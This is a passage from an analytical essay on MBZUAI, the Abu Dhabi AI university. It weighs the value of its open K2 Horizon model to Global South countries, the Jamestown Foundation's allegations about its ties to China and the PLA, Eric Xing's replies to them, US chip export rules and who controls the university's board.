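A country that adopts a free model still needs a data centre and engineers to run it. MBZUAI's best reply is that it also trains people. Its students come from around 50 countries, many of them in the Global South, and the UAE pays for their education. But the university also considers it a success that most graduates stay in the UAE. An Egyptian or Indonesian graduate who settles in Abu Dhabi leaves their home country with one fewer engineer. Keeping graduates in the UAE therefore conflicts with building expertise in their home countries, at least in the short run. The workshop report lists the migration of skilled workers to richer countries among the dangers of AI.

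IFM also can't recall a model once people have copied it, so it couldn't switch off K2 Horizon if someone found a way to use it for fraud or hacking. The added danger is limited because K2 Horizon is some way behind the frontier and criminals have other free models to choose from. Poorer countries may still be less able to cope with such misuse. In Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research group Digital Futures Lab, said the Global South was putting AI into hospitals, schools and government while remaining under-represented in the world's safety institutions.

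### From California to Abu Dhabi?

Essam Sharaf, a former prime minister of Egypt, warned at a forum in Cairo that AI could deepen the Global South's dependence on foreign software, data, computing power and knowledge. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported his remarks while promoting China's open models as the solution, but his warning applies to any foreign supplier, including China and the UAE. A country that replaces an American service with K2 Horizon still depends on a foreign developer for the next version.

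The country could at least keep running the copy it has. Xing could add that another laboratory could use the data and code to continue the work if IFM stopped. But that laboratory would need a lot of computing power, because the shared training text alone contains 22 trillion tokens.

Xing could better reply that K2 Horizon gives governments another supplier. *China's AI push to the Global South* (CKGSB Knowledge, 2026) reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed an open-source AI community at the September 2026 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes the UAE. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing was considering curbs on its own models at the same time. A government that has built its services on Chinese models would want an alternative if those curbs came in, so K2 Horizon is useful to such a government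 even if it is never the best model available.

This is still less than Xing wants for the UAE, which he says should own its models. The workshop report sets the same standard for the Global South, calling for "full ownership of the model lifecycle", from training data to deployment. It also warns that adapting somebody else's model can be so easy and rewarding that a country never invests in its own. By that standard, K2 Horizon would help Egypt most if Egyptian researchers used its data and code to learn to build their own models.

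## Between Washington and Beijing: the dispute over MBZUAI's ties

The countries that might use MBZUAI's models and the American officials who decide on its chips both have reason to ask whose side the university is on. Xing has given two answers, and he held both at once. In the September 2024 interview that MBZUAI published, he said the UAE was creating "a neutral, safe platform for collaboration". The same interview also mentions the UAE's "strong alignment with the United States". In July 2025 he told Goldman that MBZUAI was an "ambassador center" for American research norms, by which he meant open source, intellectual freedom and scientific transparency.

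### Xing on the United States and China

"There is no AI war," Xing told Goldman. He thought the United States was "way ahead in ideas, in people, and in the innovation environment", and that censorship, limited hardware and a weaker culture of bottom-up innovation held China back. He said many top engineers in America are of Chinese origin but became top engineers only after studying and working there.

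Xing's point about people has not held up well. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. CNN's *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026) describes an "increasingly tight technology race". Xing spoke more than a year before either article, and he may still be right about the innovation environment, which is harder to measure.

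He also warned that the United States needs institutions like MBZUAI if it wants influence in AI: "Otherwise, other countries will step in and define the direction." The warning is a little odd from someone who sees no contest, though countries can compete for influence without being at war. It has become more persuasive as China has caught up, and CNN suggests that many countries may find China's offer more attractive than America's. But MBZUAI's critics worry about technology leaks, and a smaller American lead makes any leak more damaging.

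### The Jamestown articles

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published two articles on MBZUAI in 2024, both by its China fellow Cheryl Yu. The first appeared on 15 August in *China Brief, Volume 24, Issue 16* (Hope, Yu and colleagues, 2024). Yu argued that the university posed a "high risk of technology transfer" to China.

Much of the article is about people. In 2017 the head of a Beijing body that coordinates talent recruitment gave Xing the title of "Zhongguancun Overseas Strategic Scientist", named after the city's technology district. An arm of the Suzhou city government invested in his company Petuum. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor who was then an MBZUAI trustee, had received an honour from groups linked to the "united front", the Communist Party's network for gaining influence outside its own ranks. Yu's list even includes Michael Brady, Xing's predecessor, because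 he held an honorary professorship at a Chinese university.

The institutional ties are more substantial. In March 2023 MBZUAI agreed to set up a joint laboratory with a Beijing company working on brain health and formed a partnership with BioMap, a biocomputing company founded by the head of the Chinese search company Baidu. Huawei provided computing services to some researchers affiliated with the university. MBZUAI had 400 Nvidia A100 chips, which the United States had barred from sale to China in October 2022.

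The second article, *MBZUAI Partners With US Tech, Collaborates With PLA Scientists* (Yu, 2024), followed on 6 September and dealt with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. Yu counted at least 167 journal papers that Mohsen Guizani, a professor of machine learning at MBZUAI, had written with researchers in China. Of these, 31 involved people from "PLA-affiliated" universities. In the article, this label covers the army's own universities and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities overseen by China's defence-industry authority. Yu does not say how many of the 31 fall into each group, or how many Guizani wrote after he joined MBZUAI.

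Some of the work did involve the army directly. Guizani wrote a paper with researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and its Academy of Military Sciences on detecting problems in networks of connected devices. Yu also found that an MBZUAI assistant professor was a professor at the Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, and that his MBZUAI biography left this out. The National University of Defense Technology and all of the Seven Sons are on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, an export blacklist.

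An appendix gives 22 examples of papers that MBZUAI researchers wrote with the Seven Sons, 17 of them with Chinese funding. Google, Microsoft and ETH Zurich were also among the institutions involved.

The papers, jobs and chips are documented, but the military benefit is an inference. Yu calls it "plausible" that the A100s are being used in research that helps the PLA, but does not identify a project in which a Chinese military researcher used them. Yu describes the joint research as "upstream of potential military applications" and accepts that much of it is theoretical work on narrow problems. Much AI research anywhere would fit that description. The first article also goes too far in referring to "chips that violate current US export controls". It shows that the United States banned their sale to China, but gives no evidence that MBZUAI bought them unlawfully.

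### Which charges Xing answered

Xing replied to the first article in an undated letter, which Jamestown received before it published the second. He accused it of relying on "guilt-by-association" without "any concrete evidence of improper technology transfer". The MBZUAI interview came out six days after the second article and repeats many of the same points.

| Charge | Xing's reply | Does it answer the charge? |
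|---|---|---|
| His 2017 title | A one-time honour at a Silicon Valley event, with no pay or duties | Yes, unless new evidence appears |
| Board members' Chinese honours and posts | Such links are common among leading scholars, and two of the people named had little or no involvement | Mostly |
| US defence research money | He receives it for work at Carnegie Mellon and has disclosed both jobs | Yes |
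| A100 chips | MBZUAI bought them legally and controls access | On the purchase, but he gives no details of who used them |
| Petuum's Chinese investors | None | No |
| Huawei, BioMap and the Beijing laboratory | Only a general denial of dealings with the Chinese state | No |
| Papers with military-linked universities | Academic contact with colleagues worldwide is normal | Barely |

In the MBZUAI interview, Xing said that as president he had never dealt with Beijing or its state-owned companies over how the university is run, whom it works with or who sponsors it. Neither article contradicts him. But his denial doesn't cover Huawei and BioMap, which are private companies, and a professor can write a paper with a military academy without the president knowing about it.

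The letter promised to respond later to claims about "a Tunisian American colleague", presumably Guizani. The interview does not mention him, the PLA or the Seven Sons, and MBZUAI does not seem to have published a fuller reply since.

Xing's best general defence is that MBZUAI publishes its work. There is little point in stealing a result that will soon appear in a journal. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes a similar, long-standing premise of American policy, that open basic research at US universities is a strategic advantage, but says this premise is now under pressure. The defence works for published results but less well for skills that people pick up by working together or for time on restricted chips, because neither appears in the paper.

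### Do American universities do the same?

In his letter, Xing argued that MBZUAI's practices were largely consistent with those of reputable universities elsewhere. Some of the harshest critics of Chinese research ties have since published evidence for this. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) found that MIT, Stanford and Oxford had collaborated extensively with Chinese laboratories embedded in the state's surveillance system. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties* (2025) accused American universities of helping China's military through their partnerships.

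But some American universities now have much stricter rules. The University of Arizona's *Research Security Policy* forbids staff any interaction with the Seven Sons, including visits and speaking engagements. It would have prohibited every paper in Yu's appendix. UC Irvine's *Prohibition on Institutional Agreements with Entities on the Section 1286 List* (2026) also covers institutions on the Entity List.

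MBZUAI does not appear to have published anything similar. Its *Contract Review Policy* (2024) requires a review of agreements with universities and governments, but professors can write a paper together without a contract. Xing's comparison is therefore weaker now, though it was fair when he made it.

### Suspicion by origin

The obvious drawback of Arizona's rule is that it covers anyone associated with the seven universities, including students. Xing warned in the MBZUAI interview that suspicion could "unfairly target individuals based on their ethnicity, educational history or national origin". He is right, and the Jamestown articles show how this happens. Yu names a researcher at MBZUAI's French laboratory because he took a bachelor's degree at Harbin in 2013, which is no evidence of anything he has done since. An accusation of helping a foreign army can damage a career even if nobody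 proves it.

Headcounts have the same problem. In *Silicon Oasis* (2025), Masa Rick, an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, counted 25 people from mainland China among MBZUAI's 77 faculty and wrote that Chinese researchers "dominate" its academic roster. That is about a third of the faculty, which is a large share but not a dominant one. Masa Rick's own list also makes the figure less alarming, because 13 of the 25 have American doctorates and only one earned a doctorate entirely in mainland China. The 25 include Xing, who is a US citizen.

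Masa Rick suggests that MBZUAI attracts US-trained Chinese scientists partly because they can work there without the scrutiny they face in America. If so, that scrutiny is helping Xing recruit them.

However, the warning does not address the complaint about Guizani, which concerns the institutions he worked with and would be the same whatever his background. Critics could get an answer to it more easily if they stopped citing the number of Chinese-born colleagues alongside it.

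### Scrutiny since 2024

Exovera's *MBZUAI University Ties to China and Russia* (2025) broadened the accusations, naming Xing for his academic and business connections in China and two other faculty members for long-standing affiliations with Russian defence-related companies. It also raised the concern that the UAE could become a "pass through" between American researchers and sanctioned organisations. Its summary does not identify any transfer that took place.

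No US agency appears to have publicly found that MBZUAI passed technology to China. When Washington eased its chip rules for the UAE in July 2026, it praised the country in the Federal Register as "a regional leader" in controlling sensitive trade, but this is little help in assessing the university. Two Democratic members of Congress, Kamlager-Dove and Meeks (2026), asked the Commerce Department in August what had changed in the UAE's conduct towards China. The Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove (2026) alleged a conflict of interest in a press release, since an Abu Dhabi royal had bought 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

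A US rule of November 2026 deals with part of the problem Yu described. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule's implications for a Chinese academic who works with a colleague in Abu Dhabi are less clear. Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, argues that the rule leaves gaps and that G42's assurances cannot settle doubts about its links to China. Outsiders need to be able to verify G42's operations and partnerships. That is a reasonable standard for MBZUAI too, and Xing's replies don't meet it, because he asks readers to trust controls he does not describe.

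By the time Masa Rick wrote, Kai-Fu Lee had left MBZUAI's board and Lisa Su, chief executive of the American chip company AMD, had joined it. Neither change is known to be a response to Jamestown.

### Who runs the university

Xing said in the MBZUAI interview that the university had operated with "full autonomy and freedom to conduct cutting-edge research" since his appointment. The board's membership gives some reason to doubt this. Masa Rick listed nine trustees in 2025, and four of them held senior government posts. One of the four was the chairman, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala and is the UAE president's special envoy to China. The other five were Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42; an adviser to Mubadala; Xing; Su; and Daniela Rus of MIT. In his 2024 letter, when the board had a different chairman, Xing had written that most members came from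 leading American and British institutions.

Al Mubarak's title as envoy is less significant than it sounds. He also sits on the board of New York University and was instrumental in bringing its campus to Abu Dhabi, so he has ties to both the United States and China. MBZUAI's board is better evidence of Abu Dhabi's control than of Beijing's. Government officials oversee the university with help from the head of the country's main AI company, so "full autonomy" overstates its independence.

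Outside critics judge freedom in the UAE harshly, but their criticisms are not specific to MBZUAI. The Human Rights Foundation (2024), a campaign group, calls the government a dictatorship that denies "basic democratic protections". Masa Rick advises students who value academic freedom to look at NYU Abu Dhabi and reconsider, but gives no examples.

Xing's claim is quite believable within computer science. The Jamestown articles support it, since MBZUAI's professors evidently chose their own co-authors, including some Washington would have preferred they avoid. But the intellectual freedom Xing says he is bringing from America also includes the freedom to study awkward subjects. A much better test would be a critical study of Emirati surveillance or G42's business, published by an MBZUAI professor who kept the job.

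### Can MBZUAI be neutral, aligned and sovereign?

American universities admit Chinese students and obey American export law, so MBZUAI can be neutral about people and still follow US rules on chips. This becomes difficult when one of its professors wants to write a paper with the National University of Defense Technology. A neutral platform would allow it, a close American ally would probably discourage it, and a sovereign country would decide for itself without worrying about its next chip licence.

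Sceptics think Abu Dhabi is avoiding the choice. Masa Rick thinks it leans towards America for chips while hedging with Chinese expertise. When G42 gave up its Chinese investments, they went to Lunate, another Emirati investment company. According to Masa Rick, CSIS researchers considered this more a reorganisation than a real divestment. Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE* cites two anonymous former senior US officials who said American intelligence believed Chinese military personnel had been at a base in Abu Dhabi. If they are right, the country is a less dependable "island" of American alignment than Xing suggests.

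His letter also said that visiting American legislators had strongly supported MBZUAI's work with US institutions, and some probably had. But in July 2024, a month before the first Jamestown article, Alper reported for Reuters that, according to a congressional spokesperson, the UAE's ambassador had "personally intervened" to stop staff of the House China committee from meeting G42. The report concerned G42 rather than the university, but if the UAE wanted to reassure Washington, it would have done better to hold the meeting.

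MBZUAI's ties can also be read more sympathetically. Samaan (2022), in *The United Arab Emirates and Sino-American Competition*, explains that the UAE used its ties with China to diversify its foreign policy while still depending heavily on American security guarantees. This is ordinary prudence for a small country, and dealing with both powers does not mean passing secrets from one to the other. The United States also gains from MBZUAI. If it treated the university as an enemy, some of those US-trained Chinese scientists might move to Beijing, where America would have less influence over them.

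The sympathetic reading of MBZUAI itself seems closer to the truth, because nobody has publicly shown an improper transfer, even after two Jamestown articles and the Exovera report. The sceptics have a stronger case about the state that owns it. The three aims can coexist if Xing settles for a modest version of each, in which the university hires people from anywhere, keeps foreign armies away from its research and its chips, and owns the models it has already built. He could make that version credible by publishing a rule on work with military institutions and letting an outside auditor check who uses the chips. Xing would have to admit that the rule would make MBZUAI less neutral, at least in Beijing's eyes.
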